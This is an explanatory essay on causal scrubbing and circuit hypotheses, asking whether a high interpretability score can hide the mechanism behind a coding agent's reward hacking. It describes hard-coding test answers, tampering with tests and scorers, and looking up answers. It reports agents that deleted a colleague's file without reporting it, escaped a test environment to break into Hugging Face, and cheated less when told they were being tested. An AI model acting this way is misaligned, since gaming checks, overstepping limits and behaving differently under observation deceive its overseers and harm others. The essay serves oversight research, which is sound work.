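# Could the unexplained part of a circuit analysis hide the cause of reward hacking?

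## Circuit hypotheses, causal scrubbing and what they leave unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for one behavior, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name. Their accounts are never complete, because some of the behavior depends on parts of the network they leave out. That gap matters less to a researcher who wants to know roughly how a model closes brackets than to one who wants to know whether a model is cheating, since the omitted parts could be causing the cheating.

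Reward hacking means getting a high score, in training or testing, in a way the designers did not intend. Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, treats reward hacking as a problem of task design, since a loosely specified task lets a model find an unintended solution that still scores well. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that a reward captures only part of what the designers want, so training strengthens a trick that satisfies the reward just as it would strengthen a real solution.

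The clearest cases of reward hacking come from programming. In a typical training task, the agent, a model that works in many steps by reading files and running commands, receives an old version of a public software project and a description of a bug. It edits the code and earns its reward if a set of tests then passes. *Coding or Cheating?* lists known tricks, including deleting the tests, exiting early with a signal of success, and special-casing the test inputs, which means writing code that recognises those inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluation group METR, describes leading models that tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned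 about AI risk, reports that agents still often hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work. In an extreme case from *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, the coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler and instead produced a lookup table that passed 97% of the validation tests and none of the held-out ones.

A milder agent receives a reward of 1 when the tests pass and 0 when they fail. It fixes the bug on most tasks but special-cases the tests on a few. For example, when asked for a function that counts the working days between two dates, it writes three lines that return the right answers for the three pairs of dates in the test file. The reward is 1 either way, so the reward record can't distinguish a real fix from a hack. A human reviewer might well catch those three lines, but can't learn from the code which computation inside the model produced them.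 That computation is the unintended reward mechanism. In this agent, it might be a few components that detect a readable test file and a hard bug, and then make an `if` statement more probable.

### Circuits and activation patching

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and small networks called MLPs transform the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The intermediate numbers it computes for a given input are called activations. Researchers draw these computations as a computational graph, with a node for each computation and an arrow wherever one feeds another.

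A circuit is a part of that graph. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* credits the concept to work by Olah and colleagues in 2020. A circuit hypothesis is a precise claim about which parts of a network produce a behavior and what each part computes. An experiment could refute, for example, the claim that "this attention head carries the information that the test file is readable, and later layers use nothing else from it." The claim that "this attention head matters for special-casing" is only half of a circuit hypothesis, because it leaves out what the head computes.

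The basic experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal value of the model on one input with its value on another and looks at what changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses it to study why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire. The experimenters ran the model on the same prompt with and without the prohibition and recorded every layer's activations at the point of decision. They then reran the prompt with the prohibition, each time replacing one layer's activation with the one from the other run. If the probability of the word changes, the layer is causally involved. They also confirmed that a run with no replacement reproduced the original probability exactly. The same could be done with the coding agent by taking one run in which it special-cases and one in which it does not, and swapping a single head's output just before the agent starts to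 write.

Often, though, the claim under test is that a component does *not* matter, and the researcher has to choose what to replace its output with. Two older methods are zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, argues instead for resampling, which uses the component's activation on a different, randomly chosen input. "Does not matter" should mean that the component carries no information about the current input that the behavior needs, not that the network would run unchanged whatever the component put out. Resampling tests this claim directly because a resampled activation has all the usual properties of the component's output except its connection to the current input.

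*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the full write-up of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes problems with replacing a component's output with zero or its average. The component may never produce these values in normal running, so the model's response to them is arbitrary. The replacement can also shift the results misleadingly. Suppose a model that predicts quantities gives larger answers when an irrelevant component is set to its average. Mean ablation will then make the component look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and will seem to improve the model on data where it guesses too low.

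In their last example, a model normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but it has learned to use M3 when M2 is off because its training sometimes switched modules off at random. Setting M2 to zero activates this backup, so performance barely changes and M2 appears unused. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input doesn't trigger the backup, so performance drops, which shows that the model does use M2.

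Later work supports the general caution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined zeroing one head at a time in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 heads. It concluded that neither a drop in performance nor the absence of one establishes a causal claim without further controls. These include checking that the performance measure has room to fall and that the effect exceeds that of comparable heads on fresh data. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that affect results but that researchers often leave implicit. It credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to the mean.

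### How causal scrubbing works

Patching usually tests one component at a time. A circuit hypothesis makes many claims at once, and each implies that certain activations can be swapped without hurting the model's performance. Causal scrubbing makes all of those swaps together and measures how much performance drops. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example of a permitted swap: if a node supposedly detects whether the input is even, its activation on one even input should work equally well in place of its activation on another.

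The procedure needs a dataset and a function that assigns a number to each item. The number is usually the model's loss, which is the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The hypothesis has three parts.

1. The model graph sets out the model's own computation as nodes and arrows. The researcher may rearrange it, splitting a sum into its terms or lumping many components into one node, provided the result stays the same on every item in the dataset.
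2. The interpretation graph is a diagram, usually much smaller, of the steps the model supposedly carries out.
3. The correspondence pairs each node of the interpretation with its own node in the model. Wherever the interpretation has an arrow, the model must have a matching one. Model nodes without a partner count as unimportant.

The correspondence only pairs interpretation nodes with model nodes and doesn't specify how to read a value off an activation, so the test it supports is also modest. If two inputs give an interpretation node the same value, their activations at the paired model node should be interchangeable.

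Redwood Research explains causal scrubbing with a toy model that takes three numbers and predicts True or False. Nodes A, B and C each read the input and feed node D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is. C and the third number are assumed to be unimportant.

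This hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. We can replace an activation with one from an equivalent input. For example, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. We can also replace anything unimportant with its value on any input. This includes C and the second and third numbers in A's input, since A supposedly ignores them.

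The algorithm applies both kinds wherever it can, working backwards from the output. It begins by picking a reference input, say (5, 6, 7) with the label True. The reference supplies the label for scoring and the value that the next replacement has to match. Then the algorithm draws further inputs at random from those that qualify. One possible draw looks like this:

| Model node | What the drawn input must match | Input drawn |
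|---|---|---|
| D | first or second number above 3: yes, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | first number above 3: yes, as in (8, 0, 4) | (9, 2, 1) |
| B | second number above 3: no, as in (8, 0, 4) | (6, 1, 5) |
| C | nothing | (2, 2, 8) |

The replacements for A and B now depend on the input drawn for D, not on the reference. The procedure is recursive, so each replacement constrains the ones a step further back, down to the raw numbers. A receives the 9 along with a second and third number from another random input, and B receives its 1 alongside numbers drawn at random in the same way. D now gets a yes from A, a no from B and irrelevant activity from C. On the reference input both A and B would have given a yes, but if D computes "at least one", the difference should not matter and the model should still answer True. The algorithm scores that answer against the reference label and repeats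 the process with many references and draws. The average score is the loss of the scrubbed model.

Each path from input to output therefore gets its own copy of the input, which the post describes as turning the graph into a tree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of this family of methods, notes that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, inside and outside the supposed circuit, whereas a standard ablation test knocks out only what lies outside it.

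Suppose the hypothesis is wrong about C, and C pushes the answer to True whenever the third number is 7, much as the coding agent special-cases a test. Take the input (1, 2, 7), with the label True. The original model answers correctly because of C. In the scrubbed model, C's activation comes from a random input, so the push usually disappears and the model answers False. When the third number isn't 7, the swap rarely changes anything. The per-input gap, which is the difference between the original and scrubbed models' performance on one input, is therefore large when the third number is 7 and small on nearly all other inputs.

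### Loss recovered, and the first results

To turn the scrubbed loss into a score, Chan and colleagues place it between two reference points:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The original loss is the untouched model's loss. For the baseline, they shuffle the labels so that the model's answers have no connection with the questions. This gives the loss expected under the empty hypothesis that inputs and outputs are unrelated. A hypothesis scores 100% if its swaps leave the original loss unchanged, and 0% if they raise it to the baseline. The score can fall below zero or rise above 100%, and they warn against reading it as a true fraction.

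They first tested a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with three layers of two attention heads each. It was trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, meaning that it has as many closing as opening parentheses and that every closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one. Earlier work had suggested how the network does this, and the hypothesis was divided into three claims. Claim 1 was that the outputs of three heads reach the final decision. Two of them test whether the counts are equal and the string begins with an opening parenthesis, and the third tests the nesting. Claim 2 added that the two counting heads get their information from an early head that records the proportion of opening parentheses. Claim 3 added a position-by-position account of how the nesting head does its check.

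| Hypothesis tested | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% |

For the full hypothesis, the score is (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or about 0.72. The score falls as the claims become more specific because specific claims allow more swaps, and small errors add up. The full hypothesis allowed the algorithm to combine up to 51 different inputs in one run of the model. A score therefore means little unless we know how specific the hypothesis is. For example, the hypothesis that everything in the network is important allows no internal swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything.

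The other subject was the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and makes that token more likely to come next. In the textbook account, an earlier head labels each token with the one before it, and the induction head searches those labels for the current token. Attention heads use queries (what a position is searching for), keys (what each position offers for matching) and values (what gets copied over). In this account, the queries and values come directly from the tokens, and the keys come from the earlier head.

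*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports tests on a two-layer attention-only model. The claims about values, keys and queries recovered 90%, 79% and 51% when tested separately, but 35% when tested together. The researchers then gradually let more information through. Allowing for first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens raised the score to 62%, and letting queries and keys draw on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Some first-layer heads turned out to attend mainly to other copies of the current token. Leaving those heads and the predecessor head unscrubbed gave 91%, but left how they work unexplained. The researchers preferred a more specific version, which recovered 86%. It treats the heads that attend to copies as if they attended only to the current token when queries are formed, and scrubs the difference.

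These percentages use a different baseline from the parenthesis figures. Here, 0% is the loss of the model with its induction heads' outputs resampled, which is 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the intact model. So 86% means 86% of the induction heads' contribution, which is the 0.053 difference between those losses. The calculation leaves out most of what the model does.

### What became of the method

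Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later reviewed the work in a comment on Redwood Research's post. Shlegeris still thought the metric was by far the most reasonable one available, but saw its main result as bad news because well-known explanations scored poorly. The team gave up interpretability research a few months later. Few others adopted the method, which Shlegeris attributed to it being a hassle to implement, to it making people's explanations look bad, and to the fact that researchers in the field cared little about checking whether their explanations were faithful. A reply in the same thread pointed to more use than that suggests, mostly on toy models, including a check of work on modular arithmetic in which the published explanation held up well.

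One of the disappointing scores was for a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model favors "Mary" over "John". The circuit's discoverers had reported that it kept 87% of that preference when they mean-ablated everything else. Alexandre Variengien, one of the discoverers, re-tested it with causal scrubbing, and the score fell to 50% in a version that left all the MLPs untouched and to 22% in a stricter version. The measurements were very noisy, with a spread larger than the averages. Variengien attributed the drop partly to resampling, which does more damage here than averaging, and partly to causal scrubbing's testing of particular paths between components, which is stricter than the earlier test of whole components. The result lowered Variengien's confidence in the explanation but did not overturn it.

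Causal scrubbing's influence has mostly been indirect. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presented ACDC, an algorithm that grew out of causal scrubbing and searches for circuits automatically. ACDC keeps the computation manageable by considering only the simplest hypotheses, in which a path either matters or does not, with no claim about what it computes. Other researchers use the name "causal scrubbing" for looser tests. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026), for example, the experimenters copy a chosen region of activations from one recording and fill in the rest from another recording picked at random.

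The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests of circuit hypotheses, despite its reputation for being strict. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that causal scrubbing can fail to distinguish features that tend to occur together.

### Choosing what to explain

Causal scrubbing can be applied to any metric the analyst chooses. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* notes that the procedure does not distinguish the model from the metric, since both are nodes in the graph. The metric can be loss, or it can be the correlation between a neuron's activity and the angle of a curve in an image. For the coding agent, at least three metrics are possible, and they suit different purposes.

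Reward is the obvious metric. The formula carries over unchanged and gives the reward recovered. A natural counterpart to the shuffled-label baseline would be to run each task's tests on code written for another task. If the intact agent passes on 90% of tasks, the mismatched code on 10% and the scrubbed agent on 74%, the hypothesis recovers 64 points out of 80, or 80% of the reward. Reward is also what the designers care about. But it gives one number for a whole run, and it counts an honest fix and a special case the same. A full explanation of the agent's reward therefore has to cover both routes, whether or not the analyst knows there are two.

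Loss on the agent's text is measured at every token, so it is much steadier, but most tokens have little to do with whether the tests pass. The third candidate is the probability of one key action, such as opening an `if` statement that compares the input with a date from the test file. This is the closest measure of the hack, but the analyst can use it only if they already suspect that action.

The choice of data matters as much. Chan and colleagues tested the parenthesis model only on randomly generated strings, on which it is almost perfect, and left out the adversarial strings it was also trained on. They tested induction only at tokens where induction tends to help. These choices were reasonable, but they limit what the scores can support. Similarly, an analyst who scrubs the coding agent only on tasks where it behaves well will get a hypothesis only about its good behavior.

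Scrubbing a whole agent run is far harder than scrubbing a single prediction, partly because there are many more paths to scrub. Causal scrubbing gives every path from input to output its own copy of the input, and the number of paths multiplies with depth. A network with six fully connected layers of ten nodes already has a million. The ACDC paper, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the method impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses for this reason. An agent run consists of thousands of predictions, each of which feeds into the next.

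Causal scrubbing can also run out of suitable replacement inputs. These must agree with the current input on the relevant feature, and Redwood Research concedes that for a detailed feature there may be none. Its example is a web text with a particular first name and surname at several exact positions, of which there is probably only one. "Has read the test file, has failed twice and is now editing the date parser" is a similarly detailed feature. Another problem is that if a swap changes one early command, the agent sees different files from then on, and the later steps of the scrubbed run no longer correspond to those of the original. A lost reward at the end might come from the removal of an important mechanism or from an incidental change to an early command.

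The practical solution is to freeze the run at a decisive moment, keep everything the agent has read and written so far, and scrub only its next prediction. Causal scrubbing can handle this case, using the probability of the key action as the measure. However, researchers again need to know which moment is decisive.

### The residual

The residual of a circuit hypothesis is whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. When measured in behavior, it is the shortfall in the hypothesis's score. The full account of the parenthesis checker left 28% of the loss unexplained. In Variengien's two re-tests, the GPT-2 small circuit left 50% and 78% of the model's preference for the right name unexplained.

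A residual can also exist in the activations. Researchers often describe these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few interpretable directions plus an error term for whatever the directions miss. This error term is the residual, and researchers have nicknamed it dark matter. The two kinds of residual need not be the same size, since a small error in the activations could have a large effect on behavior or none.

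An analyst can use causal scrubbing to test whether the unexplained part of an activation matters to a behavior. The analyst writes the activation as a predicted part plus a leftover, declares the leftover unimportant, and swaps it with leftovers from other inputs to see how much of the behavior is lost. Researchers did this with the copy-seeking heads in the induction model. For a related use of the method, the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* allows an analyst to leave an error term unexplained only as long as it is unstructured. If the model does something systematic with the error term, the explanation has to include that too.

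The unintended reward mechanism may lie in the part of the agent's computation that the circuit hypothesis leaves unexplained. If the coding agent special-cases only a few tests, a hypothesis that explains its legitimate solutions could recover nearly all of the reward. Researchers might then conclude that they understand the agent, even though the hack is among the parts they set aside as unimportant.

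The reply is that a mechanism that earns reward must affect the agent's behavior on the inputs where it acts. Scrubbing would remove that effect and the agent would lose the reward, so the tasks on which it cheats would show a large gap between the original and scrubbed model, even if the average gap were small. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses the same idea. It starts from a trusted set of inputs on which researchers believe the model succeeds for the intended reasons, then flags any new input on which the mechanism that explains the trusted set does not produce the behavior.

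## How much reward hacking a high average score can conceal

Suppose the coding agent attempts 10,000 tasks and passes the tests on 8,000 of them. It fixes the bug in 7,900 cases and special-cases the tests in the other 100. Suppose also that a circuit hypothesis fully explains the honest fixes but doesn't explain the special-casing at all. Causal scrubbing then preserves every honest fix and breaks every hack, so the scrubbed agent passes 7,900 tasks. With zero reward as the baseline, the reward recovered is 7,900 / 8,000, or 98.75%. That is higher than the score of any of Redwood's hypotheses about parentheses or induction, even though this hypothesis leaves out the behavior that worries the designers.

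A stricter baseline barely changes the result. If code written for other tasks would pass 1,000 of the 10,000, the score becomes (7,900 − 1,000) / (8,000 − 1,000), or 98.57%.

The calculation works for any score. If the agent passes 8,000 tasks, these are the numbers of passes that a hypothesis can leave unexplained:

| Reward recovered | Passes left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 72% | 2,240 |
| 86% | 1,120 |
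| 90% | 800 |
| 98.75% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 8 |

The first two scores come from Redwood's full hypothesis about the parenthesis checker and its best specific hypothesis about induction. Redwood measured them in loss, so they are only loosely comparable to reward. In practice, many of the unexplained passes would be real fixes that the hypothesis describes imperfectly. But the analyst can't tell how many from the score alone, and all of them could be hacks.

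### A limit on how common the hacks can be

The average also gives the analyst some reassurance. Call the mean per-input gap δ, and suppose that no input has a negative gap. If a share *s* of the inputs each have a gap of at least Δ, those inputs alone contribute at least *s*Δ to the mean. So *s*Δ can't exceed δ, which gives

*s* ≤ δ / Δ

This is Markov's inequality. In the example, the agent loses 100 passes over 10,000 tasks, so δ = 0.01. If scrubbing turns a hacked pass into a failure, the gap on that task is Δ = 1. So at most 1% of the tasks can contain such a hack, and here exactly 1% do. The analyst can calculate this upper limit without knowing what the hack is or where in the network it happens.

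The assumption about negative gaps matters because scrubbing sometimes improves the model's performance on an input, and those gains can cancel the losses from hacks. The bound is also weaker when Δ is small, as it can be when an agent special-cases tests on a task it could have solved honestly. The scrubbed agent may solve that task honestly instead. If it succeeds half the time, the gap in pass rate is only 0.5, and a mean gap of 0.01 allows such hacks on up to 2% of tasks. If it succeeds nine times out of ten, the gap is 0.1 and the limit rises to 10%.

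The analyst also has to estimate δ from a sample. If hacks occur on 1% of tasks, a random sample of 300 tasks will contain no hacks about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A scrubbing test on 300 tasks with no lost passes is therefore only moderate evidence that the rate is below 1%, and the same result on 50 tasks is very weak evidence. Even a very large sample only bounds the rate on tasks like those in the sample. For example, an agent that special-cases tests when it can read the test file will do so more often in an environment where it can read every test file.

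The bound also doesn't limit the harm a hack can do. Each pass earns a reward of 1, whether the agent wrote three bad lines of date arithmetic or broke into another computer to find the answers, so both would add the same amount to δ.

### Current rates of cheating

Whether a 1% gap is small depends on how often models cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a reward-hacking benchmark for 20 models. The benchmark measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that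 the testers repeated each variant five times.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The table below shows what these rates would mean for an analyst whose hypothesis explains all of a model's honest successes and none of its cheating. It assumes that each model passes 80% of its tasks, that every cheating run passes, and that scrubbing removes all the passes from cheating runs. The rates are real, but the last column is only an illustration.

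| Model | Runs with cheating | Reward recovered if the hypothesis misses all of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 21.5% |

A hypothesis with a mean gap of 0.01 could miss all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating would not fit in a gap that small, and a hypothesis with a decent score for that model would have to explain much of it. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen fall between these two. A 90% score would be excellent for a circuit analysis, but it could still leave out everything Neon does when it cheats. A score of 72%, like that of the parenthesis hypothesis, could miss all of Hydrogen's cheating.

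Rates are higher in security work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on 23 hacking challenges and audited 1,518 runs individually. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and some read the answer from files in the test infrastructure. A hypothesis that explained only the legitimate solutions would recover about 63% of the average reward. Earlier audits had suggested that cheating was much rarer. NIST, for example, found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, another set of security challenges. An analyst who took 0.3% as the likely rate might well dismiss a gap of several percentage points as imprecision in the hypothesis.

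The rate for a single model can also vary widely from test to test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the Gray Swan results, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. On a different benchmark, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls them very tentative. If the effect is real, though, an analyst who scrubs Fable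 5.2 on tasks that look like tests could measure a small gap and derive a bound that is correct for those tasks but doesn't hold for the model's ordinary work.

Two reported incidents show how much the harm can vary. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. InternetUA describes a more serious case from July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. If one run in 10,000 ended like that, it would add at most 0.0001 to the mean gap.

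### The dispute over explaining 99%

Some researchers think that even 99% may be too low a standard, while others think that interpretability can be useful at much lower scores. Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated this in a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* They discussed language models in general and were mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. The argument also applies to reward hacking, with some differences.

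Shlegeris argued that an explanation could earn a very high average score without covering anything about the parts of the model that are "actually smart". Researchers often use mean ablation as the baseline. Shlegeris said that GPT-2 small is already most of the way from that baseline to GPT-4, although it has almost none of the abilities that make GPT-4 interesting. Nanda suggested measuring how much of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation covers. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the same number, so researchers would still have to decide how high it needs to be.

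Greenblatt estimated that if an explanation recovers less than about 98% of GPT-4's advantage over a simple baseline on web text, the explained part performs no better than GPT-3.5, the previous generation. The baseline is a model that predicts each token from its overall frequency, or from the single token before it. Greenblatt cautioned that the numbers were approximate and needed checking. To illustrate with invented figures, if the baseline has a loss of 7 and the strong model a loss of 2, a 98% explanation would have a loss of 2.1. That difference of 0.1 might separate one generation of models from the next.

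Greenblatt worried that an explanation covering 90% of performance might cover only "stuff which didn't present a safety concern". Grammar, common phrases and well-known facts account for most of a language model's success at predicting text, and weaker models have learned these too. The explanation might also include some of what is new in GPT-4, but Greenblatt pointed out that we can't tell from the score.

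The coding agent's equivalent of grammar is the routine skill of reading files, making edits and running commands, which both honest fixes and hacks depend on. A hypothesis that explained this skill well could recover much of the agent's performance and still leave out the step where the agent chooses between fixing the bug and special-casing the tests.

Nanda found the 98% argument compelling but doubted that it settled the matter. Nanda said GPT-4 probably gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being 1% better at everything, and that those few things may account for most of the safety-relevant difference. Nanda cited earlier work which found that larger models differ from smaller ones mainly by predicting more tokens almost perfectly, though that work used models much smaller than GPT-3.5. If Nanda is right, researchers could look for the inputs on which the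 stronger model does better and explain its behavior on them, without raising the average over all text.

To test this idea, Shlegeris suggested choosing a task on which a large model is far better than a small one and finding an explanation that accounts for 80% of the difference. Nanda thought of using hard multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt expected the project to be much harder than any previous work in the field, and Shlegeris expected Nanda's students to fail but thought the attempt worthwhile. For reward hacking, the natural version would be to compare an agent before and after the training that taught it to hack, and measure how much of the change in its behavior the hypothesis accounts for.

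Nanda also questioned whether all of the lost performance reflects missing understanding, because replacing activations can disturb a network in ways that have little to do with the hypothesis. For example, it can change the scale that the network uses to normalize its activations, bring in odd information from another input, or break a pair of heads that normally cancel each other out. Shlegeris was unpersuaded and saw no reason to blame the method when the explanation might be wrong. If one head partly cancels another, a complete explanation would include that. Greenblatt was open to letting researchers retrain the rest of the model around their explanation, which might remove some of this damage, but saw difficulties with that too.

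Clumsy replacements enlarge δ, which makes the bound on hacking looser than it needs to be. They also make any remaining gap harder to interpret, because the gap may only reflect damage from the replacements. Nanda agreed that a truly different algorithm in an unexplained 50% would be very bad, but an analyst can't tell that case from mere damage by the score alone.

Nanda and Shlegeris interpreted the same figures for the best explanations then available differently. Nanda's example was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating a word that has already appeared. Nanda's students could recover 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text by restricting it to that behavior, and 30–40% with a more specific account of how it produces the behavior. They also sampled at random from the cases where the head helped most and found almost nothing except variants of the same behavior.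 Nanda took this as a sign of real structure. Shlegeris answered that 30–40% is not a complete explanation and that safety might require "many nines of reliability". Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented that the main difficulty is practical, since no one reaches 99% even on pieces of behavior while keeping the explanation small.

It is unclear whether interpretability has to be nearly complete to be useful. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, guessed in a comment that most people in the field don't rely on explaining almost all of a model's performance. Marks gave the example of an image classifier that had to tell kinds of birds apart when irrelevant features, such as the location, tended to match the kind of bird. Researchers worked out roughly which attention heads dealt with texture, color and location, then switched off the ones most likely to respond to irrelevant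 features. The classifier then generalized as they wanted, although they understood the heads only vaguely. Greenblatt replied that the task was probably easy enough for the model to do even with a large part of it removed, and warned that a decomposition can look good while "hiding arbitrary stuff in the residual".

In the dialogue, Habryka similarly hoped only to catch obvious scheming that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Greenblatt thought a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, would do this better. Nanda agreed that a probe was the first thing to try.

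Much of the disagreement depends on the analyst's goal. An analyst who wants to find the special-casing mechanism needs only a small piece of the explanation, provided it is the right piece. The 100 hacked tasks in the opening example would each show a gap of 1, so the analyst would know where to start. Showing that an agent has no such mechanism requires accounting for nearly everything. Nanda conceded this about one ambitious plan to list every feature in a model and confirm that none is deceptive. The plan would have to account for something like 99.9%. Greenblatt went further and expected that even successful interpretability work would be unlikely to shift the odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten, because the unexplained components could contain the scheming.

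In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully and described interpretability as one useful tool among many.

### What the percentages mean

The argument over 90% and 99% depends on the percentages having a clear meaning, which the inventors of causal scrubbing came to doubt. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, one of them wrote that their "biggest regret" was having thought they knew how to interpret the numbers. A score near 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. But the commenter found two readings of a 20% or 50% score plausible: the explanation could be mostly right with some details missing, or too incomplete to be useful for safety.

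The parenthesis checker shows how much the score depends on the baseline. Redwood's full hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, with a scrubbed loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings in the dataset were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573. The scrubbed model was therefore worse at the task than a constant guess, as one of the researchers later acknowledged.

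The 72% looks respectable only because the shuffled-label baseline has such a high loss, 4.30. The original model is almost always extremely confident, so with shuffled labels it is confidently wrong on many strings. Compared with that baseline, even a loss of 1.22 looks like a large improvement. The table below shows Redwood's scores recalculated with the constant guess as 0%.

| Hypothesis tested | Loss | Recovered, compared with shuffled labels | Recovered, compared with a constant guess |
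|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The author who raised the point still thought the explanation was meaningful. The scrubbed model keeps the original's high confidence, so each error adds a lot to its loss. A simple adjustment to make its answers less extreme would probably bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. This is a fair defense, and it means the scrubbed model retains information about which strings are balanced. But it would be a serious mistake to read "72%" as "we understand about three-quarters of this network".

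Induction heads are another example. In the 2023 dialogue, Shlegeris guessed that the statement "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of what the heads do. When Nanda asked what would happen if researchers replaced the heads with a short program that does strict induction, Shlegeris estimated that the program would recover perhaps 10–20% of the loss, and Greenblatt thought that was about right. So the same statement could score below 1% by one person's sense of how much there is to explain and up to 20% by the loss recovered.

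Reward is a more stable measure. It runs from 0 to 1, so a few confident mistakes can't dominate the average, and the change of baseline in the opening example moved the score by less than a fifth of a point. Reward is also far more sensitive to hacking than loss on the agent's text. Suppose each run contains 20,000 tokens, the agent special-cases the tests in 1% of runs, and scrubbing cuts the probability of the key token from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss on that token rises by about 2.2, but the average over all tokens in all runs rises by only about 0.000001. Even if the loss rose by as much on 50 tokens in each hacked run, the average would rise by only about 0.00005. With the invented loss figures used earlier, where the baseline and the model are 5 apart, the hypothesis would still score about 99.999% with every hack missing.

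A target of 99% means little until the analyst has said what it is 99% of. The Redwood Research author proposed judging an explanation by what people can do with it. The suggested tests included whether it helps them construct inputs that make the model fail, and whether it lets them distinguish between different mechanisms the model is using. The second test is relevant to reward hacking because an agent can earn the same reward by fixing bugs or by special-casing tests. Researchers would still use the score to guide their search for explanations, much as developers train language models to predict text but judge them on other abilities.

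### Guarantees that cover every input

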